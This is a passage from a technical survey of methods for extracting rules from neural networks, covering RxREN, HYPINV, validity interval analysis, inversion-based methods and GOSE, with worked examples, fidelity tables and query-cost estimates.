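Since the last rule becomes "otherwise", the outcome depends on which of the two identical rules comes first. If the rule for class 0 comes first, the rules are right in three of the four cases and fail only on (0, 0). Pruning and adjusting can't improve on this. If the rule for class 1 comes first, the rules are right only on (0, 0). Pruning then deletes both conditions, one after the other, because neither deletion lowers accuracy. This leaves the same answer for every input, which is right half the time.

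Choosing the ranges better wouldn't solve the problem, because RxREN writes one rule per class and each rule covers a single box. Each class here consists of two opposite corners of a square, and any box that contains two opposite corners contains all four. One box per class can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. The same limit applies to continuous inputs. If patients are at risk when a hormone level is either too low or too high, one range can't describe the risk group, and the rules work only if the range describes the healthy group and the risk group is the "otherwise" class.

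### Results on small data sets

Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar tested RxREN on six public data sets covering irises, breast cancer, hepatitis, diabetes, radar signals and credit applications. The sets range from 150 flowers to 1,000 credit applicants, and about half the examples in each were used for training. Augasta reports that on the breast cancer data, RxREN produced the fewest rules of the methods compared, with high accuracy, but neither the number of rules nor their accuracy measures fidelity to the network.

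Jacinto and colleagues do report fidelity, for their modified version. On the iris data, they used α = 0.25. No input was dispensable, since removing even the least important one, sepal width, changed the answer for 48 of the 150 flowers. Pruning then reduced six ranges to these rules, with sizes in centimetres:

1. If petal length is at most 5.8 and petal width is between 1.0 and 1.5, versicolor.
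2. Otherwise, if petal width is at least 1.4, virginica.
3. Otherwise, setosa.

Setosa got no range of its own. It has by far the smallest petals of the three species, so setting a petal measurement to zero presumably makes any flower look like setosa, and the setosas themselves stay right. (The paper's count puts 50 of the errors for petal length in setosa, but the range it then calculates belongs to virginica, so this is probably a slip.)

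The rules agree with the network on 96% of the flowers and classify 94.67% correctly. These are the same flowers that supplied the ranges. One of the intermediate fidelity scores shows this, because 75.33% is 113 flowers out of 150 and is impossible with a test set of 75 or 30. Dancey's results showed that a tree can reach 97% fidelity on this data set without learning anything from the network.

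For breast cancer, the modified version produced a single rule. Pruning cut the rule from five conditions to two and raised its fidelity from 88.58% to 92.27%. The paper describes the data as 699 cases with nine features, but the rule uses features 23 and 24. The percentages fit a different Wisconsin data set, which has 569 cases and 30 features. Jacinto and colleagues don't run the original RxREN on the same networks, so their results don't show how much the switch from accuracy to fidelity helped.

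### Results on larger data sets

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, tested RxREN on much larger problems. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 15 data sets of 12,000 to 581,000 examples, and extracted rules with five methods, including TREPAN and a later version of RxREN called RxNCM. These are the fidelity figures, in percent, for seven of the data sets and the average over all 15:

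| Data set | Classes | Rules from RxREN | RxREN fidelity | RxNCM fidelity | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | 2 | 2 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| Credit card default | 2 | 1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Space shuttle | 7 | 1 | 77.5 | 12.1 | 92.6 |
| Income above $50,000 | 2 | 4 | 69.7 | 29.9 | 90.0 |
| Connect 4 | 3 | 7 | 22.3 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 97.0 |
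| Letter recognition | 26 | 1 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Average of all 15 | | | 46.4 | 41.0 | 69.9 |

TREPAN's fidelity was higher than RxREN's on 14 data sets and equal on the other. Even RxREN's good scores mean less than they seem to. On the credit card default data set, it extracted a single rule that gives every client the same answer. The rule matches the network on 92.5% of clients only because the network gives that answer to 92.5% of them.

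By Vilone and Longo's counts, RxREN's rules predict only one class on 13 of the 15 data sets, so their fidelity there depends mostly on how often the network predicts that class. On bank marketing, where the network predicts whether a customer will open a deposit account, the rules evidently predict the rarer class. Their fidelity is 7%, and reversing every answer would have raised it to 93%.

Vilone and Longo say RxREN and RxNCM performed poorly because both analyse each input separately and ignore interactions between inputs. The exclusive-or example supports this explanation. Redundant inputs are a less likely cause, because Vilone and Longo removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair before training.

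The size of the data may matter too. A range runs from the lowest value to the highest, so more examples can widen it but never narrow it. With tens of thousands of examples, a single unusual case can stretch a range to cover nearly all of them. The α test is a problem when there are many classes. Even at the lowest setting, 0.1, a class needs more than a tenth of an input's errors to get a range, so at most nine classes can have one. If the errors were spread evenly over 26 letters, each letter would have about 4% and none would get a range.

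However, the version of RxREN in this experiment seems to differ from the published one. Each of its rules has exactly one condition, and on one data set with seven classes it produced 18 rules. The published method joins the ranges into at most one rule per class and ends with an "otherwise" rule, which would have let the rules predict at least one more class. The results may therefore underestimate RxREN, though we can't tell by how much.

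Vilone and Longo also ranked the five methods on all eight measures together and found almost no significant differences. This is a weak defence of RxREN, because the measures include the number of rules and whether answers stay the same after small changes to the input, and a rule that gives every input the same answer does very well on both.

### What later versions changed

Biswas, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced RxNCM in 2017, in *Rule Extraction from Training Data Using Neural Network*. It is also pedagogical, but it calculates the ranges from correctly classified examples as well as misclassified ones. In the garden example, including plots 1 and 2 would give a heat range of 2 to 8 for "water" straight away, whereas RxREN found the lower limit of 2 only in its last step.

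But this change can make the ranges too wide to separate the classes. After an input is dropped, the network either still classifies an example correctly or now gets it wrong, so the two groups together include every example. If RxNCM counts both groups in full, the range for a class runs from the input's lowest to its highest value in that class, and dropping the input no longer affects it. "Don't water" would then get a dryness range of 1 to 6 and a heat range of 0 to 9, which overlap heavily with those for "water". For exclusive-or, both bits would range from 0 to 1 in both classes, so each rule would cover all four cases.

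Vilone and Longo's measurements fit this pattern. The average overlap between pairs of rules exceeded 70% of the examples on 10 of their 15 data sets for RxNCM, but on only two for RxREN. RxNCM had the higher fidelity on five data sets and RxREN on nine, so including the correctly classified examples didn't generally improve fidelity.

Other successors examine the network's internals. RE-Re-RX combines RxREN's ranges with Re-RX, an earlier method that produces separate rules for discrete and continuous inputs. For continuous inputs, Re-RX uses hyperplane rules, which fit badly when the boundary is curved. RE-Re-RX replaces these with ranges calculated from both correctly classified and misclassified examples. For discrete inputs, RE-Re-RX builds a C4.5 tree. If a rule covers enough examples and makes too many errors, RE-Re-RX runs again on the data that the rule covers, so a class can have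 several rules.

RE-Re-RX prunes the network by the size of its weights, so it isn't pedagogical. It trains the network with a penalty on large weights, deletes a connection from an input to a hidden unit when the product of its weight and the hidden unit's outgoing weight is small enough, and retrains. An auditor who can only query the network couldn't do this. The rules also describe the retrained network, which may not behave exactly like the original.

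ERENNR, by Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha, extends the idea of ranges to hidden units. It describes each hidden unit by ranges of the inputs and each output unit by a logical combination of hidden units, then builds the rules by working backwards from the output layer. The "E" stands for "eclectic", but ERENNR is decompositional as El Mekkaoui and colleagues define the term, because it analyzes the network unit by unit. Chakraborty and colleagues report simple and accurate rules on 11 data sets.

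A still later method in this line, RE-E-NNS, was compared with Re-RX, RE-Re-RX, ERENNR and a version of ERENNR for networks with several hidden layers, using ten-fold cross-validation on 12 data sets. All four use the network's internals, so the comparison doesn't show whether that extra access gives better rules than RxREN's blanked-out inputs. Zilke also borrowed RxREN's way of discarding inputs for DeepRED, a decompositional method for deep networks.

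## How does HYPINV work back from outputs to rules, and does it need the weights?

HYPINV starts from the output value at the decision boundary, searches for inputs that produce it, and describes the boundary near those inputs with hyperplane rules. TREPAN and RxREN instead start from inputs and record the network's outputs.

### Searching for an input that gives a chosen output

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the examples. Network inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003), in *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, set out the procedure three years before the HYPINV paper. If the network's output f(x) runs from 0 to 1, the decision boundary is where it equals 0.5, so the target t is 0.5. The search reduces the error

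E = ½(f(x) − t)²

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input. The gradient of E is (f(x) − t)∇f(x), and E falls fastest in the opposite direction, so each step changes the input by the rule

x ← x − η(f(x) − t)∇f(x)

where η sets the size of the step. When the output is too low, this moves x in the direction that raises it, and when the output is too high, it moves x the other way. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page from a network simulator's manual, adds a stopping rule, which ends the search once the output is within a preset distance of the target.

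Suppose a network with two inputs computes

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − x₁² − x₂²)))

Its output is above 0.5 exactly when x₁² + x₂² < 1, so it accepts the points inside a circle of radius 1. The gradient is −2f(1 − f) × (x₁, x₂), which always points towards the centre. With η = 4, a search from the point (1.2, 1.6) goes as follows:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.05 |
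| 1 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The third step goes slightly too far, and the fourth corrects it. The result, (0.6, 0.8), is on the circle because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

A search can also get stuck if it starts at the exact centre of the circle, where the gradient is zero and the input never moves. Where the network is very confident, the gradient is so small that the input barely moves. For example, multiplying the exponent in this network by 10 leaves the boundary where it is, but the output at (1.2, 1.6) falls to about 10⁻¹³ and the gradient almost vanishes. Saad and colleagues run the search from many random starting points, which gives some protection against getting stuck and also finds many different boundary points.

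Yousefzadeh (2019), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, calls any input on the boundary a "flip point" and looks for the one closest to a given input. The difference between the two is the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. Gradient descent finds the closest flip point in the circle example, but in general it may stop at a boundary point further away.

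Saad and colleagues used inversion to improve a network's training, not to extract rules. Their network predicted from eight flight parameters, such as altitude, speed and roll angle, whether a fighter pilot could eject safely. Each simulated ejection took about four seconds, so covering the input space with a reasonably fine grid would have taken about 35 years. Instead, they trained the network on 100 random cases, inverted it to find inputs near its decision boundary, ran the simulator on those inputs and added the results to the training data. The test error fell by 67% after one round and by 72% after two. In five runs that started with 3,000 cases, the average improvement was only 14%. The experiment shows that inversion can find useful boundary points for a problem with eight inputs.

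### From boundary points to rules

*NN2Rules* outlines how HYPINV turns these points into rules. It moves a training input to the decision boundary by following the gradient, then uses the boundary point and the gradient there to define a hyperplane. If x* is the boundary point, the condition for the higher-output side is

∇f(x*) · (x − x*) > 0

The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so this hyperplane touches the boundary at x* and has the same slope there. In the circle example, the gradient at (0.6, 0.8) is (−0.3, −0.4), and the condition simplifies to

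0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ < 1

This line is the circle's tangent at that point. One tangent describes only a small part of a curved boundary, so HYPINV combines several. According to *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), HYPINV's rules join hyperplanes with "and" and "or".

For a network without hidden units, one hyperplane is enough. Craven's five-input network, for example, outputs "true" when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9. Its gradient is proportional to (6, 4, 4, 0, −4) everywhere, so a single boundary point gives the complete rule. However, that point might be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.75, with the other inputs at 0. Real cases have only true-or-false inputs, so HYPINV works here only if the network accepts values in between.

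Saad and Wunsch say that HYPINV can reach any desired fidelity, but that higher fidelity requires more complex rules. They also say that, to their knowledge, it is the only pedagogical method that extracts hyperplane rules from networks with continuous or binary inputs. NeuroLinear, an earlier system by Setiono and Liu, also extracted such rules, but it is not pedagogical. Setiono and Liu found that slanted boundaries greatly reduced the number of rules while keeping the networks' accuracy.

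Saad and Wunsch's paper includes an information-theoretic treatment of rule extraction. They applied HYPINV to synthetic problems and one real aerospace problem, and compared it with similar algorithms on benchmark data. *Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, a Texas Tech University dissertation on the same technique, describes similar tests. It also compares the technique with a causality index, which measures an input's influence by multiplying the weights on the paths from that input to the output. The aerospace problem is probably the ejection seat, since the dissertation also covers query-based learning.

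Both abstracts claim arbitrarily high fidelity but give no fidelity scores or rule counts, and *NN2Rules* gives none for HYPINV either. The claim is easier to assess with a shape whose area we can calculate.

### Approximating a circle with tangents

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 4-by-4 square, and the network accepts only those inside a circle of radius 1 at its centre. HYPINV's rule accepts a point if it is on the inner side of every tangent. With n evenly spaced tangents, the accepted region is a polygon with n sides and an area of n × tan(π/n). The circle's area is π, so

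fidelity = 1 − (n × tan(π/n) − π)/16

| Tangents | Area accepted by the rule | Fidelity | Share of accepted points that the network rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 3.31 | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 3.18 | 99.7% | 1.3% |

A tangent never cuts into the circle, so all the errors are points just outside it. Doubling the number of tangents reduces the disagreement to about a quarter, and 26 tangents are enough for 99.9% fidelity. As Saad and Wunsch say, any fidelity below 100% is possible, but each tangent adds another weighted sum for a person to read.

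The fidelity column makes the four-sided rule look better than it is. A rule that rejects every point agrees with the network on 80.4% of the square, because the circle covers only 19.6% of it. The network rejects more than a fifth of the points that the four-sided rule accepts.

Evenly spaced tangents are also the best case. If four tangents touch the circle at random points, there is a 50% chance that all four points lie on the same half of the circle. In that case, the tangents leave the region open on one side, so the rule accepts points all the way to the edge of the square. With eight random tangents, this chance falls to about 6%.

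### Curves, gaps and extra inputs

Joining tangents with "and" works only for convex regions. Suppose the network accepts a ring between circles of radius 1 and 1.5. The tangents around the hole each accept the side facing outwards, and no point is on the outer side of all of them. The rule therefore has to accept any point on the outer side of at least one inner tangent and the inner side of every outer tangent.

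Separate regions cause a different problem. If a network accepts two circles side by side, the tangent at the right edge of the left circle excludes the whole right circle, and the tangent at the left edge of the right circle excludes the whole left one. Joining all the tangents with "and" therefore gives a rule that accepts nothing. The rule needs one group of tangents for each circle, with "or" between the groups, so the boundary points have to be grouped by circle. Querying the network at points along the line between two boundary points can help with this. If the network rejects some of those points, the two boundary points probably belong in different groups.

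The search can also miss a small region completely. If the network accepts an extra circle of radius 0.1 in a corner of the square, the search is unlikely to reach it from its starting points. Leaving the circle out lowers fidelity by only 0.2 percentage points, so a fidelity target would give no reason to keep looking.

Extra inputs make the approximation much harder. With ten inputs, the circle becomes a ten-dimensional ball. The simplest rule uses two tangent hyperplanes for each input, which together form a box around the ball. The ball fills 78.5% of this box with two inputs but only 0.25% with ten, so with ten inputs the network would reject more than 99% of the points that the rule accepts.

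If each input ranges from −2 to 2, the rule's fidelity would still be 99.9%. The network accepts only about two points in a million, so it and the rule both reject almost every point, and a rule that rejected every point would have even higher fidelity.

We can avoid this distortion by measuring how closely the hyperplanes wrap around the ball. With two inputs and 16 tangents, no corner is more than 2% farther from the center than the circle's edge is. Each tangent stays that close only in directions within 11.25 degrees of the point where it touches the circle. Covering every direction this closely takes at least 105 tangents with three inputs and more than 18 million with ten.

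This calculation is for a boundary that curves in every direction. A network whose boundary consists of a few nearly flat pieces would need far fewer hyperplanes, even with many inputs. The promise of arbitrary fidelity is therefore more useful when the boundary is flatter.

### Is HYPINV pedagogical?

HYPINV's search uses the gradient, and the usual way to calculate it is backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers. For a network with one hidden layer of logistic units, the result is

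∂f/∂xᵢ = f(1 − f) × Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wⱼᵢ

Here hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to that unit, and vⱼ is the weight from the unit to the output. The formula requires every weight in the network and the output of every hidden unit. Saad and colleagues' 2003 inversion procedure works this way, passing the error back through the network while keeping the weights fixed. HYPINV's gradient version is therefore not a black-box method in the usual sense, unless someone else runs the backward pass and returns only the gradient.

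However, someone who can see the network's numerical scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. At (0.6, 0.8) in the circle example, the output is 0.5. Raising x₁ by 0.01 lowers the output to 0.49698, and raising x₂ by 0.01 instead lowers it to 0.49598. The estimated gradient is (−0.3025, −0.4025), close to the true gradient of (−0.3, −0.4).

Estimating the gradient this way takes n + 1 queries for n inputs, so the ejection network would need nine per step, and a network for 784-pixel images would need 785. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, however many inputs there are. The estimates also depend on precise scores. If the network's scores were rounded to two decimals, all three outputs above would be 0.50 and the estimated gradient would be zero.

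Saad and Wunsch also present an evolutionary version of the search. It needs no gradient to find the boundary, like the genetic algorithms that some other methods use to choose queries, but it needs numerical scores. With class labels alone, every output is 0 or 1, so every candidate is equally far from the target of 0.5 and the search has nothing to guide it.

A single boundary point doesn't give the slope of the boundary. An evolutionary search would have to find several neighbouring boundary points and fit a hyperplane through them, or estimate the gradient at one point. So the evolutionary version can work without the weights, but finding the slope takes extra queries.

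In principle, class labels alone are enough to find hyperplane rules, without access to the weights. A search can start with one input that the network accepts and one that it rejects, query the point halfway between them, and replace whichever end has the same label with that point. Twenty such queries shrink the distance between the ends to about a millionth of the original. Repeating the search along n slightly different lines gives n nearby boundary points, which are usually enough to determine a hyperplane in n dimensions. With eight input variables, one hyperplane would take about 160 queries, plus those needed to find the starting points. Saad and Wunsch's abstract doesn't describe such a version of HYPINV.

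Whether HYPINV is pedagogical also depends on what the word describes. Its rules are as pedagogical as TREPAN's in that none of them describe hidden units, and the gradients it uses depend only on the function the network computes. HYPINV could therefore extract the same rules from two networks that compute the same function with completely different weights.

The more common definition, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues follow, classifies a method by what it uses. HYPINV is then eclectic when it backpropagates gradients through the weights, and pedagogical when it relies only on queries. This definition is more useful to auditors, who have to know before starting whether the method will work with the access they have.

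### Validity interval analysis

Surveys disagree about validity interval analysis (VIA) because of the same ambiguity. Thrun uses VIA to prove rules about a network in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. VIA can sometimes show that the network gives the same class to every input in a region, even when there are infinitely many, whereas TREPAN can only sample them.

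To prove the rule "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", VIA assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give each unit an interval that contains its output. The box sets the intervals for the inputs, and the hidden units start with the full range from 0 to 1.
2. Restrict the output unit to values that would mean "not C".
3. Go forward through the layers. Work out the smallest and largest weighted sum that each unit can receive, and narrow its interval to match.
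4. Go backward through the layers, removing values that could not lead to the outputs still allowed.
5. Repeat until the intervals stop changing. If an interval becomes empty, no input in the box can produce "not C", and the rule is proved.

Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. In Craven's five-input network, for example, the weighted sum is at least 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The network outputs "false" only when the sum is 0 or less, so VIA would find a contradiction and prove the rule.

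VIA only checks rules, so something else has to propose them. Thrun starts with a single input, which forms a box of zero size, and gradually enlarges the box as long as VIA can still prove the rule. Another option is to start with a very general rule, such as "everything is in C", and split it whenever the proof fails.

Thrun tested the first approach on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to distinguish safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into its table. Under one rule, the arm was safe if the second joint's angle was at most 90.5° and the third's at most 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of all configurations, and VIA had removed eight of its ten original limits.

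Few later rules were as general:

| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(According to Thrun's text, 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average, which doesn't fit these figures.) The remaining configurations lie mostly near the decision boundary, where only small boxes fit. These percentages measure coverage, not fidelity. VIA has proved that each rule matches the network wherever it applies, but the rules make no prediction for configurations they don't cover.

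VIA can also fail to prove a true rule. It analyses each layer separately, and Thrun acknowledges that this can leave the intervals wider than they should be. It is also slow, because each proof requires many runs of linear programming.

Surveys have given VIA all three labels. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class it as eclectic, and *NN2Rules* lists it as pedagogical. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) seems to treat it as decompositional, since it mentions VIA while discussing those methods. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes a linear-programming check like VIA's under pedagogical methods, and says the main advantage of these methods is that they don't depend on the network's internal structure.

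Ren (2008), in the thesis *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, calls VIA one of the earliest methods to treat the network as a black box. But Ren illustrates VIA by multiplying input ranges by two weights, both equal to 2, and a black-box method has no access to the weights.

VIA is eclectic in the sense used by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, because it needs the network's weights. Queries can replace the weights in finding HYPINV's gradients, but not in VIA, because a finite number of queries can't prove anything about every point in a continuous box without further knowledge of the network. The pedagogical label is still understandable, since VIA's rules link inputs directly to outputs and Thrun stresses that it analyses the network as a whole.

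### Inversion with boxes and polyhedra

HYPINV inverts a network to find one boundary point at a time. Two other methods use inversion to find whole regions, and both rely on the weights.

Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, replace the single input with a box. They start from one point, calculate the range of outputs that the box can produce, and use gradient descent to move the box's lower and upper limits. The target range is 0.5 to 1 for the chosen class and 0 to 0.5 for every other class. The box usually grows until it touches the edge of the class. The method then picks a point that no rule covers yet and starts again.

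The calculated range always includes every output the box can produce, so a box that meets the target contains no misclassified points. But the range may be too wide, so the method may reject boxes that would have made correct rules. Suppose two hidden units are identical and the output depends on their difference, which is always zero. If each unit's output can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.73, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.23 to 0.23 for the difference.

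Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested ten networks on each of four small data sets with at most six inputs. On the balance-scale data, an average of 331 rules covered 74% of the points where exactly one output unit was active. Covering 95% took 2,963 rules, although the data set has only 625 examples. On the first of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmarks, about 47,000 rules covered 81% of the points. That problem has only 432 possible cases, so a table of the network's answer to each would have been far shorter, and most of the rules must describe in-between values that never occur.

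A few networks had much simpler descriptions. For one network trained on liver-disorder data, 64 rules covered everything. But the method looks for uncovered points on a grid, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, works back from the output with polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. The basic step is exact for weighted sums. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and the outputs of interest satisfy Ay ≤ c. Substituting gives

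(AW)x ≤ c − Ab

which is another set of linear inequalities and thus another polyhedron, this time in terms of the layer's inputs. Transfer functions such as the logistic bend the flat faces, so one polyhedron is generally no longer enough, and Maire uses unions of them. Maire reports that the fidelity of the resulting rules can be made arbitrarily high, seven years before Saad and Wunsch made the same claim for HYPINV. The matrix W in this formula consists of the layer's weights, so the method can't run on queries alone.

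### Finding the boundary with queries alone

GOSE shows that a method can search for the decision boundary and still treat the model as a black box. Ren and Garcez (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, present it under the name GSVMORC. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, often after transforming the inputs so that the boundary can curve. GOSE uses only the machine's replies to queries:

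1. Generate inputs from a kernel density estimate of all the features together, and ask the machine to classify them.
2. Group inputs of the same class into clusters.
3. Pair inputs from clusters of opposite classes, and search between them for a boundary point by repeated halving.
4. From each boundary point, find the largest box in which the machine gives only one class.
5. Enlarge the boxes where possible, then remove overlaps and rules that aren't needed.

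In the circle example, the third step might start with (0.3, 0.4), which the network accepts, and (1.2, 1.6), which it rejects. These points are 0.5 and 2 units from the centre. The network rejects the halfway point, at 1.25 units, so the search continues between 0.5 and 1.25. After ten queries the remaining gap is about 0.0015.

As published, GOSE also receives each input's distance from the boundary, which it uses to decide when to stop halving the search interval. Class labels alone would be enough, since the search could stop once the ends of the interval are close together. GOSE needs no gradient because its rules are boxes rather than tangents.

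Unlike VIA, GOSE can't prove its rules. It tests a box by querying about 1,000 points spread evenly through it. If the points were random and all had the same label, one could be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the box belonged to another class.

Ren and Garcez report 100% fidelity on the iris data, the breast-cancer data and the first MONK's problem, and 99.1% and 98.5% on the other two MONK's problems. The iris and breast-cancer figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy scores, which are 89.33% for the rules and 91.33% for the machine on iris, and about 89% and 94% on breast cancer. With perfect fidelity, the rules and the machine would be equally accurate on each dataset. The mismatch may arise because the fidelity scores leave out inputs that no rule covers, while the accuracy scores count them as errors.

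The rule sets are also large. GOSE extracted about ten rules per class for iris, each with four conditions, and 107 rules for breast cancer, averaging 7.2 conditions each. A modified version of RxREN described its iris network with three short rules, though with lower reported fidelity.

### What each method has to be given

This table lists the minimum access each method needs. The second row for HYPINV covers a variant that would replace backpropagation with extra queries.

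| Method | Needed from the model | Also needed | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Class labels | Training inputs, to model the data | Tree with m-of-n tests |
| RxREN | Class labels | Training inputs and their true classes | Ranges, at most one rule per class |
| HYPINV with backpropagation | Weights, or gradients from someone who has them | Starting inputs | Hyperplanes |
| HYPINV with estimated gradients | Scores, from n + 1 queries per gradient | Starting inputs | Hyperplanes |
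| HYPINV with evolutionary search | Scores, with extra queries for each slope | A set of candidate inputs | Hyperplanes |
| Validity interval analysis | Weights | Candidate rules, or inputs to grow them from | Boxes, or other linear conditions |
| Interval inversion | Weights | Starting inputs | Boxes |
| Polyhedral inversion | Weights | A target region for the output | Polyhedra |
| GOSE | Class labels (the published version also uses distances) | Sample inputs, to model the data | Boxes |

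## What does higher fidelity cost in queries, time and rule size?

An extraction method can often match its network more closely by submitting more queries, searching longer for good rules, or producing more of them. Queries take time if the network is slow and cost money if its provider charges for each answer. Longer searches take more computation, and larger sets of rules are harder to read.

### Counting the queries

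Suppose a network has 20 inputs and two classes, and an auditor has 1,000 training examples. These are rough query counts under simple assumptions:

| Method | Assumptions | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree on relabelled data | One query per training example | 1,000 |
| TREPAN, 1995 settings | 15 splits, 1,000 examples for each | 12,000 |
| TREPAN, thesis settings | 31 splits, 10,000 examples at every node | 625,000 |
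| RxREN | Removes 10 inputs one at a time and fails to remove an eleventh | 31,000 |
| HYPINV with backpropagation | 50 boundary points, 20 steps to reach each | 1,050, plus 1,050 backward passes |
| HYPINV with estimated gradients | The same | 22,050 |
| Full truth table | Every input is true or false | 1,048,576 |

The 1995 version of TREPAN needs fewer than 15,000 queries (1,000 for each of 15 nodes) because the training examples count towards each node's quota. They fill the root's quota. In a balanced tree, the next three levels have 2, 4 and 8 nodes to split, which need 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. The training examples supply 1,000 of these at each level, so TREPAN generates the other 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000. Relabelling the training data brings the total to 12,000 queries. The purity tests add few queries, since a leaf needs about 52 examples and 62 training examples reach each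 leaf on average.

The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis gives every new node a full sample of 10,000 examples, even if the node ends up as a leaf. A balanced tree with 31 splits has 63 nodes, so it needs 630,000 examples, nearly all of them synthetic.

RxREN runs the training examples through the network once unchanged and once with each of the 20 inputs set to zero, which makes 21 passes. These passes already show the effect of removing the least important input, so only the next ten removal attempts need a new pass. That gives 31 passes of 1,000 queries each, or slightly fewer queries if the network misclassifies some examples, because RxREN drops those. Pruning the rules takes no queries, because RxREN only compares the rules' predictions with classes it already has.

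HYPINV's query count depends most on the assumptions. The search in the circle example took four steps, but a harder search could take many more, and the number of boundary points depends on how curved the boundary is. With 20 inputs, each estimated gradient takes 21 queries. A 20-step search needs 21 gradients, including a final one at the boundary, so each hyperplane takes 21 × 21 = 441 queries. This excludes any queries used to combine the hyperplanes into rules.

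Most of those 441 queries are used to find the boundary, but finding it doesn't require gradients. An auditor who has one input from each class could find a boundary point in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the interval between the two inputs, then estimate the gradient once. This would take 41 queries per hyperplane, or 2,050 for all 50.

### The cost of searching for rules

For a small network, the queries are often the fastest part of extraction. A network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output needs 420 multiplications per query, so TREPAN's 12,000 queries need about 5 million. A computer that does a billion multiplications per second would finish them in about 5 milliseconds.

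TREPAN's search for m-of-n tests takes far more work. With 20 continuous inputs and 1,000 training examples at the root, it can have nearly 20,000 thresholds to consider. The thesis version keeps two tests at a time and can extend each in two ways, so one round of the search can involve up to 80,000 candidates. Evaluating that many candidates on 1,000 examples takes 80 million checks, and the search may run for several rounds at every node. The actual number of checks is usually much smaller because TREPAN skips many of the thresholds.

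In Craven's worst-case analysis, the time needed to search for m-of-n tests grows with the square of the number of examples. This search still dominates the worst-case running time when the oracle is slower, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares every query with all of its training examples.

Measured running times are scarce. Craven and Shavlik report none for TREPAN. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) leave the question of how much computation explanations require to future research. In *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, Bologna and Hayashi (2018) describe their method as fast on data sets of up to about 7,000 examples, but expect it to be too slow for big data.

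General claims about speed also conflict. According to *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, pedagogical methods run faster than decompositional ones, whereas Craven judged that decompositional methods, which work unit by unit, usually take less computation. Which kind is faster probably depends on the size of the network, because adding hidden units doesn't slow a pedagogical method's search but does add work for a method that writes rules for each unit.

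### How the form of the rules limits fidelity

Some errors remain no matter how many queries a method uses. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network outputs "yes" when x₂ > x₁. Its decision boundary is the diagonal of the unit square.

A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase. Suppose the tree cuts the square into k vertical strips of equal width and, in each strip, answers "yes" above the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree and the network then disagree on two small triangles per strip. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k) at right angles, so its area is 1/(8k²). With 2k triangles, the total disagreement is

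2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

Each strip needs two leaves, one for "yes" and one for "no":

| Strips | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |
| 250 | 500 | 99.9% |

No other tree of this kind can do better with the same number of leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses that rectangle over a horizontal distance d, the rectangle contains a d-by-d square that the diagonal cuts in half, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least d²/2. These distances add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal for all L leaves, which gives 1/(2L). Better queries can help a method find this tree, but they can't reduce the error below 1/(2L).

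More inputs make the problem worse. Suppose the network instead answers "yes" when a third input exceeds the average of the first two. Dividing x₁ and x₂ into k equal parts each gives k² columns, and the tree disagrees with the network on 1/(6k) of inputs. Reaching 99% fidelity takes k = 17, which gives 289 columns with two leaves each, or 578 leaves.

A hyperplane rule is exact in both cases. For the diagonal, the rule is "x₂ > x₁", and HYPINV would need only one boundary point to find it.

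### Which is easier to read?

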